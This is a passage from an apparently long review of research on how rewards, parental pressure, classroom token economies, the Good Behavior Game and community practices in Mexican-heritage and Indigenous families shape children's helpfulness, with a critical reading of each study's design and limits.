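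Because this study was an experiment, it provides stronger evidence about cause than any of the surveys. But the participants were adults, and their task, watching for spots of light, didn't involve helping anyone. A stranger's tone of voice during one session is also very different from years of parental affection. The experiment supports the general idea that reasons and a lack of pressure help people internalize a rule, but it doesn't show that they make children kinder.

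In sticker experiments with puppets, choosing freely to give up a sticker made American preschoolers more generous. For Chinese preschoolers, a reason from their mother increased generosity more than a free choice did.

Weinstein and Ryan (2010), in *When Helping Helps*, examined freely chosen helping in four studies, including one that used daily diaries and others that varied whether people helped by choice or under pressure. Helpers felt better when they had acted freely, and so did the people they helped. The researchers attribute this to greater satisfaction of the three needs. Gebauer and colleagues (2008), in *Pleasure and pressure based prosocial motivation*, similarly found that people who helped because they felt pressured had more negative feelings and were no more satisfied with their lives.

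These results are about how people feel, not how much they help. A teenager who visits her grandmother out of guilt may enjoy the visits less than her brother does but still go more often. To show that pressure also makes helping less dependable, researchers would have to follow people like them long enough to see whether those who feel pressured are more likely to stop.

### Following children over time

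Few studies have followed conditional regard over time. In one described by Haines and Schutte, Assor and colleagues (2020) asked pregnant women about their attitudes toward conditional regard and later observed how their children coped with failure. Mothers who favored conditional regard tended to have preschoolers who reacted more helplessly. The children's behavior could not have shaped attitudes measured before they were born, which rules out one of the main alternative explanations. Shared genes could still explain the link, and the study did not measure kindness.

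Otterpohl and colleagues (2021), also cited in the meta-analysis, found signs that parents' conditional regard and their children's characteristics influence each other. For example, a father may withhold affection from a son who seems too worried about failing, which could then make the son worry more.

The most recent study of motivation and helping over time is less relevant than it appears. In *The Longitudinal Relationship Between Intrinsic Motivation, Grade Motivation and Prosocial Behavior*, Niu, Liu and Yan (2026) surveyed 862 Chinese students aged 12 to 15 twice, six months apart. Students with more intrinsic motivation at the start reported more prosocial behavior later, even after accounting for their earlier prosocial behavior. Caring more about grades did not predict later prosocial behavior, and earlier prosocial behavior did not predict either kind of motivation.

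But the study measured motivation for learning, not for helping. One of the three statements used to measure intrinsic motivation was "Learning makes me feel that life is meaningful," which describes valuing learning at least as much as enjoying it. The result could mean that teenagers who find meaning in one part of life also find it in others. It provides little evidence about whether a child who helps for her own reasons at 12 will still be helping at 15. Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring the same children's reasons for helping several times.

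### Do children everywhere need autonomy?

In 1991, psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that people in many societies prioritize duty and the wishes of their group. If so, the need for autonomy may be a Western value that psychologists have mistaken for a universal one. A child who grows up expecting to obey may feel secure rather than controlled when her parents tell her clearly what they want.

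Defenders of the theory reply that autonomy is different from independence. A girl acts autonomously if she willingly follows her mother's advice because she trusts her, and she can be independent while acting under pressure. In *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with 238 studies from 38 countries. They compared autonomy support with psychological control, in which they included conditional regard, guilt, threats and harsh punishment.

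Children whose parents supported their autonomy had greater well-being (*r* = .30), and children of controlling parents had more anxiety, depression and negative feelings (*r* = .26). Neither link differed reliably by region, or by how much a country valued individualism and deference to authority. This is strong evidence against the view that only Western children benefit from autonomy.

Almost half of the studies in the meta-analysis came from North America, and too few came from Africa, South America or Oceania to analyze those regions. About three-quarters measured everything at one time. When someone outside the family rated the parents, the link between control and distress was no longer reliable, so some of that link may reflect how unhappy children see their families. One of the theory's two founders was also among the researchers. More importantly, the meta-analysis measured well-being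 and not kindness, so parental pressure could make children unhappy everywhere and still affect their helping differently across societies.

The reply about willing obedience also makes the theory harder to test. If a Chinese child does well after following her mother's orders, a supporter of the theory can say she must have obeyed willingly. This answer is convincing only if researchers measure how free the children feel before looking at how they turn out.

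### Reasons that young children cannot report

The theory's four categories are hardest to apply to children as young as those in most of the reward experiments. Adults can say whether they visit a friend out of guilt or conviction, but preschoolers' unreliable answers in the sticker experiments suggest that a three-year-old may not distinguish between such motives. The youngest sample in the meta-analysis of conditional regard had an average age of ten.

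Besides being hard to measure, a toddler's motives may be mixed. Roth's two kinds of helping were separate in students in their twenties, but that does not show they are separate in two-year-olds.

Supporters of the theory can answer that children's behavior may reveal what they cannot put into words. Introjection should make helping rigid. A child who feels she has to share will press her crayons on a brother who doesn't want them, while one who cares about him will ask what he wants. Researchers could watch for this difference in children too young to answer questions. They could also observe how parents respond when a child refuses to share, instead of asking the child to remember it 15 years later.

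Such observations would have to separate conditional affection from firmness. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish psychological control from firm, fair rules, which they think can help children learn to regulate themselves. A mother can insist that her son put the cups in the box and be just as affectionate if he doesn't. Infants in Uganda and Britain whose mothers insisted more on help were more helpful to an experimenter. This seems to count against the theory, but the researchers rated how much the mothers insisted, not whether their affection depended on the infants helping.

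## Pupils given tokens and points for good behavior

A teacher with 25 pupils has less time than a parent to sit down with a child and explain why sharing matters, and many schools manage behavior with stickers, points and prizes. The most systematic version is the token economy, in which pupils earn tokens or points for good behavior and exchange them for rewards. Psychologists were using token economies with psychiatric patients by the mid-1960s and soon brought them into classrooms.

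Most school programs of this kind reward pupils for following rules, which is not the same as prosocial behavior. Tokens can make a classroom calmer without making the children kinder. A girl can sit still and raise her hand all year without helping anyone, and she may even have to break a rule to help, for example by leaving her seat without permission to pick up a classmate's crayons.

### How a token economy works

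Suppose a second-grade teacher wants her pupils to stop calling out. She first has to define the target behavior, and she chooses "raises a hand and waits" because "being good" is too vague for her to count or for a seven-year-old to aim at. She then counts for a week without giving any tokens. One boy, Felix, raises his hand about four times a day and calls out about 16 times.

Next she decides how many tokens Felix will need for ten minutes of drawing on Friday. He will earn one token each time he raises his hand. If he needs 20, he can earn the drawing time every week without changing his behavior. If he needs 100, he has to raise his hand every time he wants to speak, and he may give up. She settles on 40, so he has to raise his hand eight times a day.

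After three weeks, Felix raises his hand 12 times a day and earns 60 tokens a week. The teacher then starts to fade out the rewards by giving a token for roughly every third raised hand, without saying which ones will count. Felix now earns about 20 tokens a week and can draw only every other Friday. Later she stops giving tokens and just nods at him. If he still raises his hand 12 times a day in June, the change has lasted without the tokens.

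The teacher could use the same system to reward pupils for lending pencils or comforting an upset classmate. Whether she should depends partly on what happens to those behaviors when the tokens stop.

### A token economy with a comparison group

Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976), in *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, tested whether tokens could undermine pupils' interest, as the Good Player certificate had undermined preschoolers' interest in drawing. They studied 44 fourth and fifth graders at a public school where many families were poor. For an hour a day, the pupils could choose among four math games, such as puzzles with geometric pieces. The school already gave certificates and trophies for completing levels in math, so the researchers used credit toward these awards as tokens. Three hours on the games that earned credit counted as one completed level.

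The researchers randomly assigned 11 pupils to each of four groups. One group earned credit only for the two games they had played most, another only for the two they had played least, and a third only for two games they picked themselves. The comparison group earned credit for all four games, so its pupils had no reason to favor any one game. Each phase lasted 13 school days. The table shows the average minutes a day that pupils spent on the games that earned credit, with the comparison group's time on matching games in brackets.

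| Games that earned credit | Before | While credit was on offer | After it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's two favorites | 19.3 (17.8) | 25.6 (15.0) | 14.7 (13.0) |
| Two the pupil picked | 14.5 (13.8) | 21.9 (14.8) | 6.8 (16.1) |
| Pupil's two least favorite | 6.7 (6.1) | 22.4 (10.6) | 3.5 (11.7) |

Pupils spent more time on the games while they were earning credit for them. Once the credit stopped, those who had picked their own games spent less than half as much time on them as they had at the start, and much less than the comparison group. These pupils had chosen which games they wanted credit for and had written their choice down for the researchers. Greene and colleagues suspect that this made them more aware that they were playing for credit. Free choice had a different effect on American preschoolers, who later became more generous, but they had chosen to give up a sticker rather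 than to earn a reward.

The other two results are less clear. Pupils rewarded for their favorite games lost interest in them, but so did the comparison group, so the credit cannot explain the decline. The overjustification hypothesis predicts the most harm in this group, because they had the most interest to lose. Pupils rewarded for their least favorite games ended up playing them much less than the comparison group played theirs, but mainly because the comparison group had started playing its least favorite games more. A 1973 dissertation by Colvin, which Greene and colleagues describe, fits the hypothesis better. Children who liked art earned tokens for using their preferred materials, and after four weeks of tokens they used those materials less than children whose tokens had not depended on what they did.

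The experiment provides good evidence that repeated rewards in a real classroom can put pupils off a particular activity. But the pupils played other math games instead, and the total time they spent on the four games hardly changed, so it does not show that tokens put them off math. The researchers also stopped giving credit abruptly, and they warned against assuming that carefully designed token economies usually do harm.

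### Tokens for behavior that is absent or rare

Behaviorists made two replies to research on undermining in 1975. Reiss and Sushinsky argued that the early experiments gave people a single reward, whereas a token economy rewards the same behavior repeatedly. The math games experiment is fairly direct evidence against this argument. Feingold and Mahoney reported that five children did an activity more after earning rewards for it, but their study had no unrewarded group for comparison.

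The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that teachers and therapists use tokens for behavior that is absent or rare, so there is little interest for the rewards to undermine. The results for dull tasks fit this argument. Greene and colleagues accept it for patients who would do nothing without a reward, but they note that schools usually pick pupils who already behave well sometimes, just less often than their classmates. Felix, for example, already raised his hand four times a day.

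The defense is even weaker when a teacher gives tokens to the whole class. If she rewards every child who lends a pencil, she rewards both a boy who never used to lend anything and a girl who already did. The experiments with toy cubes and marbles suggest that the girl is the one at risk of losing motivation. The teacher could give tokens only to the boy, but the girl might reasonably wonder why he gets a reward and she doesn't.

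### The Good Behavior Game

The best-studied classroom reward program is the Good Behavior Game, which Barrish, Saunders and Wolf introduced in the United States in 1969. *Game over?* describes the version that English schools used. The teacher divides the class into teams of up to seven, mixing boys with girls and well-behaved pupils with disruptive ones. During ordinary classwork, the teams must follow four rules: work quietly, be polite to others, get permission before leaving their seats, and follow directions. The teacher records each time a pupil breaks a rule but otherwise does not interact with the class.

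Every team with four or fewer violations wins, so the teams don't have to beat one another. Early in the year, the winners get tangible prizes such as stickers as soon as the game ends. Later, they wait until the end of the day for prizes such as free time. Teachers start with three ten-minute games a week and are supposed to build up to half an hour every day.

Only the rule about politeness concerns how pupils treat one another, and children can be polite without being helpful. A teacher could give points for helping instead. *Examining a Positive Variation of the Good Behavior Game* describes a version in which teams earn rewards for positive behavior while the teacher ignores disruption, but this version is still meant mostly to reduce disruption.

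### First graders in Baltimore, followed to adulthood

Much of the game's reputation comes from two trials in Baltimore. Humphrey, Hennessey and colleagues (2022) summarize both in *The Good Behaviour Game intervention to improve behavioural and other outcomes*, a review of 14 randomized trials. The first Baltimore trial, published in 1993, involved 864 children aged six and seven in 42 classrooms. Teachers and classmates rated children who had played the game as less aggressive.

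When researchers followed up the children at ages 19 to 21, they found less alcohol abuse and antisocial personality disorder among those who had played. Men who had played also had lower rates of drug abuse, smoking, and suicidal thoughts and attempts. The reduction in antisocial personality disorder appeared among the men whom teachers had rated most aggressive in first grade.

These results are remarkable for a classroom game, but there are reasons for caution. The trial reported effects for subgroups, such as boys or the most aggressive children, rather than for everyone assigned to play. Humphrey and colleagues point out that this increases the risk of bias. Two analyses of the same children at ages 11 and 12 also produced different results. One showed less aggression among the most aggressive boys, and the other showed no effect. In the second Baltimore trial, with 678 children, pupils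 who had played the game were less likely to have conduct disorder five years later. But their schools had also improved the curriculum and given extra support to children who needed it, so the game may not have caused the difference.

Neither trial measured whether children helped or shared more. A boy who stops hitting his classmates benefits them, but he may not be any more willing to lend them things.

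### Two years of the game in English schools

A much larger trial in England did measure prosocial behavior. From 2015 to 2017, 38 primary schools played the game with one year group while 39 others carried on as usual. The 3,084 children were six or seven at the start. According to *Game over?*, teachers rated prosocial behavior slightly lower in the schools that played (*d* = −0.11), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The game had almost no effect on disruptive behavior (*d* = 0.06) or concentration problems (*d* = 0.02).

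One explanation is that teachers did not play the game enough. They averaged fewer than two games a week, each lasting about 15 minutes, and about a quarter of the schools stopped early. But *The Good Behaviour Game*, a summary by the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that funded the trial, reports that classes that followed the program closely did no better. Some teachers also disliked the rule against talking to pupils during the game, because children with additional needs lost their usual support.

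Another possible explanation is that the other schools were already doing something similar. In a survey described in *Playing the long game* (Troncoso and Humphrey, 2021), 60 percent of teachers in those schools gave prizes for good behavior at least weekly, and 67 percent gave group rewards. The trial therefore compared one set of rewards with another. The game added little to what English teachers normally do, but we cannot tell from this trial how children would behave in schools that gave no prizes.

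Other trials had more encouraging results. The table covers the four trials in the review that tested the game by itself and measured prosocial behavior.

| Trial | Children | Who rated prosocial behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2018 | 3,084 | Teachers | No reliable effect |
| Canada, 2018 | 3,393 | Teachers | Improved |
| Northern Ireland, 2019 | 353 | Teachers | No reliable effect overall |
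| Estonia, 2020 | 708 | Teachers and parents | Improved |

In a trial in Northern Ireland, prosocial behavior improved among boys and poorer children but declined among those learning English as an additional language. These mixed results may be due to chance, since the trial was small and tested many outcomes.

All the trials except the English one used a version called PAX, in which teachers also write notes praising pupils and parents get activities to do at home. Most of the Canadian classes also played the game every day. Either difference might explain why children became more prosocial in Canada and Estonia, but so might the way teachers rated them. Teachers who have spent a year running a program probably want to see it work, and they are likely to notice the kindness they have been praising.

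A 2021 meta-analysis of six of the 14 trials found small improvements, of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, in conduct problems and in how well children got on with their peers. Classmates' ratings showed both improvements, which makes it less likely that teachers' hopes explain them. But teachers' own ratings showed no reliable improvement in how well children got on with their peers. Four of the eight trials that the meta-analysis did not cover found overall effects of 0.11 to 0.42 across various kinds of behavior.

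### Rewards across a whole school

Schoolwide positive behavior support extends the approach beyond the classroom. *A cluster randomized trial to evaluate external support for the implementation* describes three tiers, in which staff teach every pupil the same expectations and routines, give extra help to groups of at-risk pupils, and make individual plans for those with serious problems. Many schools also give pupils who meet the expectations tickets they can spend on small prizes or privileges.

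In randomized trials, schools using the program have had fewer disciplinary problems, and staff and pupils have felt safer. The trial most relevant to helping, published by Catherine Bradshaw, Tracy Waasdorp and Philip Leaf in 2012, included 12,344 children in 37 Maryland elementary schools. Over four school years, teachers in schools using the program rated children as more prosocial and less disruptive than teachers in the other schools did. Children in the program schools were also 33 percent less likely to be sent to the office for misbehaving.

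Teachers decide whom to send to the office, and the program encourages them to deal with minor trouble themselves, so the drop in office visits doesn't necessarily mean that children behaved a third better. The ratings of prosocial behavior have the same weakness as those in Canada, because they came from the staff who ran the program. The trial also can't separate the effect of the tickets from that of the clear expectations, consistent discipline and extra help, so it doesn't show that the rewards made children kinder. It is still evidence that a school can use rewards as part of a larger program without teachers seeing children become less kind.

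### From the classroom to the playground

A token economy is of limited use if pupils behave well only where they can earn tokens. This had been a weak point from the start. Greene and colleagues quote a 1975 review in which Alan Kazdin, a leading researcher on token economies, saw a "major void" in methods for making good behavior last and carry over to other settings.

Two years later, Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer explained part of the problem in *An Implicit Technology of Generalization*. Psychologists often taught a behavior in one place and then just checked whether it appeared elsewhere, which Stokes and Baer called "train and hope." They argued for planning how the behavior would carry over. Felix's teacher could ask the music teacher and the lunch staff to give tokens too, so that he doesn't connect raising his hand with one adult. She could make the tokens unpredictable, as she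 did when she started fading them. She could also choose behavior that other people will naturally reward. If Felix lends pencils, his classmates may thank him and lend him theirs, giving him a reason to continue after the tokens stop.

A Swedish trial shows that the effects of a program run entirely in the classroom can be limited to the classroom. In *Classroom effects of a preventive behavioral management program*, Djamnezhad, Bergström and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the Good Behavior Game in 43 classrooms over a school year. Teachers gave prizes less often as the year went on, and in the spring they used activities meant to help good behavior spread. Conduct problems in the classroom fell by 0.17 standard deviations among pupils who played and by 0.01 among those who did not. In hallways, bathrooms and schoolyards, they rose slightly in both groups, by 0.08 and 0.06.

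The trial included only five schools, so it could not measure any of these effects precisely. But the pattern fits two Norwegian evaluations that Djamnezhad and colleagues describe. A classroom management program did not improve behavior in common areas, whereas schoolwide positive behavior support, which included specific plans for those areas, improved it within a year. This difference would be expected if improvements carry over to other settings only when a program plans for it, although the programs also differed in other ways.

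Researchers seldom check whether the effects last. Only four of the 14 trials of the Good Behavior Game followed children after the program ended. Troncoso and Humphrey cite a large meta-analysis of school programs for social and emotional skills in which only 15 percent of the studies collected data at least six months after the program ended.

The English trial is one of the exceptions, because teachers kept rating the children for two years after the game stopped. Humphrey and colleagues compared the two groups at each follow-up and found no effect on prosocial behavior. Troncoso and Humphrey analyzed how each child's ratings changed over all five years of data and found that the game had improved prosocial behavior among the 485 children who showed signs of conduct problems at the start. This result is promising but tentative, because the two analyses used much the same data. The teachers'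 rating scale also mixes empathy with following rules, so some of these children may have become more obedient without becoming more caring.

The follow-up also provides some of the only evidence on whether years of team prizes leave children less helpful once the prizes stop. Teachers saw no such decline, but the children reported slightly less support from friends two years after the game ended (*d* = −0.20). The result makes large, lasting harm from this game unlikely. Because most of the comparison schools also gave prizes, it leaves open whether prizes in general reduce helping.

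Even behavior that lasts may not be internalized. If tokens come unpredictably, Felix may keep raising his hand in June because he thinks he could get another one at any moment. A behaviorist might be satisfied with that because Felix is still raising his hand. Greene and colleagues think behavior is more likely to spread if children come to see their own reasons for it. They recommend using rewards no larger than necessary, fading them gradually, and teaching pupils to judge and reward their own behavior. These suggestions overlap a good deal with those of Stokes and Baer, but they are meant to change how a child explains his behavior as well as the consequences that follow it.

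### Alfie Kohn's case against rewards in schools

The American education writer Alfie Kohn became the best-known critic of programs like these. *Caring Kids* (Kohn, 1991) describes schools that put up photographs of helpful children, seated them at a special cafeteria table or paid them. Kohn calls such rewards bribes. He considers them better than punishment but thinks they have the same basic fault, because they teach a child to ask what she will get for doing as she is told. He wants her to ask what kind of person she wants to be and, better still, what kind of classroom she and her classmates want.

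Some of Kohn's evidence is about helping. In one study he cites, women who were paid to answer a questionnaire were less likely than unpaid women to agree to a similar unpaid request a few days later. In others, children rewarded for donating and adults paid for helping were less likely to describe themselves as people who wanted to help. He also cites the link between mothers' use of rewards and less generous children, but that link does not show that the rewards made the children less generous.

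Kohn was among the critics of Cameron and Pierce's 1994 meta-analysis. Cameron and Pierce replied that teachers can avoid harm by tying rewards to a clear standard. This advice suits schoolwork better than kindness, because a teacher can set a standard for long division more easily than for comforting a classmate.

Kohn argues that rewards give children no reason to keep behaving well once the rewards are gone. Yet the Baltimore game seems to have had benefits more than ten years after the last prize, which would be hard to explain if reward programs were useless in the long run. A supporter of Kohn could answer that the prizes may not have caused those benefits. The game also gave children clear rules and put aggressive boys on teams with classmates who wanted them to do well, and boys who became less disruptive may have made more friends.

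Kohn also counts praise among the harmful rewards, which goes further than the evidence on helping, since praise did no visible harm in the experiments with toy cubes and marbles. He concedes that keeping a classroom safe can sometimes require the kind of behavior management he criticizes. His argument is strongest on rewards for helping and much weaker against a teacher who uses a few tokens to stop pupils from throwing chairs.

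### A program without prizes

Kohn's alternative is the Child Development Project, which began in the suburbs of San Ramon Valley, California, in the 1982–83 school year. Its teachers avoided both rewards and punishments. Pupils worked in groups without competing for grades, read stories that prompted discussions about values, and held class meetings to plan activities and solve problems. Older children worked with younger ones, and classes did community service. Teachers still set limits but were supposed to explain why.

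The project's staff matched two sets of three elementary schools and flipped a coin to decide which set would get the program. They then followed children from kindergarten, using interviews and classroom observations. According to Kohn, children in the program more often helped and cooperated without being asked, and they were more likely to consider everyone's needs when discussing a conflict. Their standardized test scores were about the same as those of the other children. He notes that the program made a difference on only some measures.

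Observing unprompted helping measures helpfulness more directly than a teacher's rating on a checklist that includes obedience. But a single coin flip between two sets of schools is a much weaker design than randomly assigning 77 schools. If one set had a better principal or friendlier families, that could account for the whole difference. The children were also mostly white and well off. Kohn, who supported the project and drew on its ideas, does not say how large the effects were.

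The project's success would not show that leaving out rewards helped, either. Its pupils had more practice than most at working together and looking after younger children, and that might have made them more helpful even if their teachers had also given out stickers. To find out, researchers could introduce the same class meetings and group work in many schools, give prizes for helping in half of those schools, and have observers who don't know which schools gave prizes watch the children at recess.

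## Children who do unpaid work at home in Indigenous and farming communities

In many Indigenous and farming families, children do a lot of the household work, and their parents rarely pay them for it. Alcalá, Mejía-Arauz and colleagues (2014), in *Children's Initiative in Contributions to Family Work in Indigenous-Heritage and Cosmopolitan Communities*, compared an Indigenous-heritage community in Guadalajara, Mexico, with a community in the same city that they call cosmopolitan. Families in the cosmopolitan community had long experience of Western schooling and the habits that go with it.

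The researchers interviewed mothers about what their six- to eight-year-olds did to help at home and how often they did it voluntarily. Many of the Indigenous-heritage children took the initiative in doing complex work for the whole family, such as looking after younger siblings, cooking or running errands. Few of the cosmopolitan children did any work for the family, and they seldom started it themselves.

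Mothers of the helpful children often said that their children had plenty of time to play and planned their own afternoons. The cosmopolitan children spent more time in adult-managed activities, so they may have helped less partly because they had less time of their own.

Michigan Public's *How To Get Your Kids To Do Chores (Without Resenting It)* (2018) repeats some of the mothers' stories. When one mother came home exhausted, her eight-year-old daughter suggested that they turn on the radio and split the cleaning. The girl would take the kitchen and her mother the living room. The reporter chose these stories because they were remarkable, so they are poor evidence of how the average child behaves.

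### Noticing what needs doing

Mexican families call a child like this *acomedida*, or *acomedido* if the child is a boy. The education researcher Andrew Coppens told Michigan Public that the word means more than obeying or helping. An acomedido child pays attention and so knows what help suits the situation. A boy who clears the table because his father told him to is obedient, but if he sees his grandmother struggling with her shopping and takes a bag, he is acomedido. Grabbing a hot pan while she is draining it would not be acomedido, even if he wants to help, because that help doesn't suit the situation.

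This kind of helpfulness would be hard to teach with a token economy. Felix's teacher had to choose a behavior she could count, such as raising a hand. A parent can put "make your bed" on a sticker chart but cannot list in advance every occasion when somebody might need help.

The psychologist Barbara Rogoff (2014) explains more broadly how children learn to help. *Learning by Observing and Pitching In to Family and Community Endeavors* describes communities that include children in most of what adults do, so they learn by watching closely and contributing. This way of learning seems especially common in Indigenous-heritage communities of the Americas.

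### Toddlers and first-graders in California

If children learn to help by joining in, the differences between communities should grow as the children get older. Coppens (2015), in *Parental Guidance and Children's Development of Collaborative Initiative*, looked for this pattern by interviewing 58 mothers in California. Half were of Mexican heritage, mostly from rural areas with large Indigenous populations, and half were middle-class European Americans. In each group, 20 mothers had a child aged two or three and nine had a child aged six or seven.

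An interviewer asked what the child did around the house and how they came to do it. Coppens scored each task from 0 for watching to 3 for something like cooking a family meal, and added up the scores. Toddlers in the two groups did about the same amount, averaging 6.5 points in the Mexican-heritage group and 5.6 in the European American group. By six or seven, the Mexican-heritage average had doubled, while the European American average had not reliably risen.

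Coppens also classified the main way each child came to help the family.

| Main way of helping | Mexican heritage, age 2–3 | European American, age 2–3 | Mexican heritage, age 6–7 | European American, age 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the child's own initiative | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| As an assigned chore, with a reward or punishment | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Most of the toddlers in both groups helped by joining in work that someone else had started. The contrast among the older children is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because each group had only nine children. The true share who help mainly on their own initiative could plausibly be from 45 to 94 percent in the Mexican-heritage community and from 2 to 43 percent in the European American one. Coppens and Rogoff (2021) report the same contrast in the published version of the research,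 *Cultural variation in the early development of initiative in children's prosocial helping*.

The older European American children did about as much as the Mexican-heritage children to look after their own rooms and belongings. For six of the nine European American children, this was mainly assigned work backed by rewards or punishments. Perhaps the parents in this group asked for this work because they cared more about tidy bedrooms than about help with dinner.

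### What parents do instead of paying

The mothers' accounts of their toddlers differed even more than the children's behavior. Of the 20 Mexican-heritage mothers, 18 described doing the housework with their two- or three-year-old, compared with two of the European American mothers. Twelve European American mothers said they kept the child away from the work or gave the child something else to do, often because they wanted to finish quickly.

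Letting young children share the work means accepting clumsy help. When an interviewer asked one Mexican-heritage mother how a parent would feel about a two-year-old who wanted to pour the laundry detergent, she rejected the suggestion that it would be frustrating. A mother quoted by Michigan Public let her son wash dishes even though he got water everywhere, because that was how he learned.

The work also has to help other people. Some middle-class mothers sweep the kitchen and then hand the broom to the child to sweep it again, which Coppens and colleagues call "mock work". Coppens thinks children soon realize they aren't contributing. Folding only their own clothes is little better, since it doesn't help anyone else.

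But parents don't always accept clumsy help. The anthropologist Suzanne Gaskins found that Maya families in Yucatán generally don't let children take part in a task until they are somewhat competent at it, so the children learn much of what they know by watching.

Most of the Mexican-heritage mothers in California also said that it was normal for a toddler to help, so they did nothing special to encourage it. This expectation may matter as much as access to real work. A child who grows up in a family where everybody helps has no reason to see setting the table as a favor that deserves a reward.

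Most European American mothers said they kept their toddlers away from housework, yet these toddlers scored almost as high as the others. This doesn't fit well with the idea that helping depends on access to work. The European American toddlers were about seven months older on average, which may have hidden a difference. Or toddlers may insist on joining in the housework whatever their mothers prefer, and stop only after years of being sent off to play.

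### Pocket money as a wage or a gift

Parents can give children money without paying them for chores. Coppens and Alcalá (2015), in *Supporting children's initiative*, examined how university students in the United States remembered their pocket money. Some recalled an allowance as a kind of contract in which their parents paid them for chores. Students of Mexican heritage had also received pocket money, but as a gift that did not depend on chores or good behavior. They thought this support had encouraged children to work with the family and take the initiative.

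In theory, it should matter whether money is a gift or a wage. A girl who receives five dollars every Saturday whatever she does cannot conclude that she washed the dishes for the money. This fits the laboratory experiments on rewards, in which payments that did not depend on the activity had no reliable effect on later interest. But the students were recalling their childhoods and explaining for themselves what had made them helpful, so their answers do not show that gifts of money work better than wages.

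Some Mexican-heritage parents may pay their children for chores. López-Fraire and Correa-Chávez (2025), in *Resilient Cultural Practices in Mexican Immigrant Families*, interviewed parents of 20 third-graders in California, all but one of them from Mexican immigrant families. Nearly all the children helped at home, and 61 percent of the mothers said they gave no reward for it, so a sizable minority may have given one. The interviewers also asked whether chores were an obligation or earned an allowance, though both or neither could be true.

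UNSW's *Chores or no chores?* (2026) recommends a compromise in which parents give children a regular allowance to teach them to manage money, don't pay them for simple everyday chores, and perhaps pay them for special jobs that require new skills. This is advice, not a research finding, but it resembles the distinction in cognitive evaluation theory between rewards that show children they are good at something and rewards given only for taking part.

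### Watching children work

Interviews depend on what mothers notice and choose to mention, but Coppens reviews several studies in which researchers observed families directly. In Gaskins's observations, Maya toddlers in Yucatán spent more than a quarter of their day watching or contributing to household work on their own initiative, and they chose to do so more often than they played. Older children there spent about half of their time outside school on household work. In a study of 30 middle-class families in Los Angeles, eight- to ten-year-olds spent 2 percent of their day on household work, and none of the children regularly helped the family without being asked.

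Different teams used different methods in each place, so the figures of 50 and 2 percent are not exactly comparable, but the gap is still far too large for mothers' pride or modesty to explain.

Farming families in Ethiopia also rely on their children. Heissler and Porter found that girls there tended to do more of the household work and boys more of the farming, and that boys worked more when the family had more livestock. Adults and children gave very similar estimates of how many hours the children worked. This gives some reason to think that parents elsewhere can also report the amount of work accurately, though it is harder for them to know why a child works.

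### Asking, insisting and waiting for the child to offer

Parents of helpful children ask for help in different ways. Rogoff told Michigan Public that Indigenous parents encourage children but do not force them, because force creates resistance. Mothers in a Mazahua community in Mexico thought that too much teaching could also weaken a child's wish to take part. Among mothers of six- and seven-year-olds, Coppens found that two of nine Mexican-heritage mothers and six of nine European American mothers used specific requests to get help for the family, a difference that could be due to chance.

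In Uganda and Britain, by contrast, infants whose mothers insisted more on their help also helped an experimenter more. Insistence may teach a 16-month-old what helping is, whereas a seven-year-old already knows and may resent being ordered to help. The results could also differ because researchers watched mothers for a few minutes in one study and relied on what mothers said in the other.

There is less evidence about praise. Coppens's interviewers asked mothers about rewards, allowances and punishments, but not about praise. A mother who never pays her son may still thank him, smile at him or tell his aunt how helpful he is. Coppens and Alcalá contrast payment with appreciation. The comparisons therefore show more clearly that children can become regular helpers without pay than that they can do so without much praise.

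### Whether children feel they have a choice

Coppens classified children as helping on their own initiative if they expected to help and looked for work to do without assignments, rewards or punishments. These criteria don't include whether a child feels free to refuse, so a child who meets them may still feel that she has to help.

Few studies have asked the children themselves about their work at home. In *Children's initiative in family household work in México* (2014), Coppens, Alcalá and colleagues questioned 16 nine- and ten-year-olds in a Mexican city, half of them from an Indigenous-heritage community. Almost all said that children want to contribute and that the work is everyone's responsibility. The Indigenous-heritage children talked more about coordinating with their families, while the others often focused on their own contributions.

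These answers suggest that many children accept the work as their own, but don't explain why some children do more of it. Both groups agreed with the same principle, but the Indigenous-heritage children more often acted on it without being told. Children of this age also know which answer an adult would like to hear, which may have influenced what they said.

Some parents leave little room for refusal. One mother interviewed by López-Fraire and Correa-Chávez said that her daughters had to help because they lived in the house and nobody in the family had a servant. Her daughters could have helped willingly because they agreed with her, or because they saw no alternative. In self-determination theory, the first motive would be identified regulation and the second would be external regulation, but a mother might describe both in the same way, by saying that her daughter just does it.

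The amount of work matters too. Heissler and Porter report that Ethiopian children took pride in their work except when it was arduous or did not fit what people expected of their sex. In one Nahua community in central Mexico, ten-year-olds often helped their families for up to 12 hours a day. Researchers there report that people valued this as full participation in adult life, but such hours leave a child little time for anything else. Praising her initiative could misrepresent work she does because her family is poor as a chosen way of raising children.

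### Other reasons these children might help more

The families in these studies differ in much more than whether they pay for chores, and the most obvious alternative explanation is need. *Children and Housework* (Lee, Schneider and Waite, 2003) cites several American studies in which children did more family work when their mothers worked longer hours outside the home. In Ethiopia, illness or a death in the family affected children's work more than household poverty did. A child may start cooking because her mother is ill, whatever her parents think about rewards.

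However, the California results are not easily explained by how much the families needed their children's help. About 48 percent of the Mexican-heritage mothers and 41 percent of the European American mothers worked full-time, as did 90 percent of the fathers in both groups. The households had about the same number of children. But many of the Mexican-heritage parents worked in fields, packing plants or construction, while many of the European American parents were teachers, managers or software developers. A farmworker may be more tired than a manager after the same number of hours, and less able to pay for a cleaner or a restaurant meal.

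Schooling is harder to rule out, because Coppens used it to choose the families. The Mexican-heritage parents all had less than 12 years of schooling and the European American parents had at least 12, so the comparison cannot separate heritage from schooling. Coppens used limited schooling as a rough sign that families had kept Indigenous practices, because many families of Indigenous descent do not claim that heritage after a long history of discrimination.

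López-Fraire and Correa-Chávez interviewed 8 mothers with less than 12 years of schooling and 12 with at least that much, and found no difference between the two groups in children's helping. This suggests that a high-school education doesn't by itself end the practice. But the mothers with more schooling averaged 12.7 years, compared with 16.5 among Coppens's European American parents, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 20.

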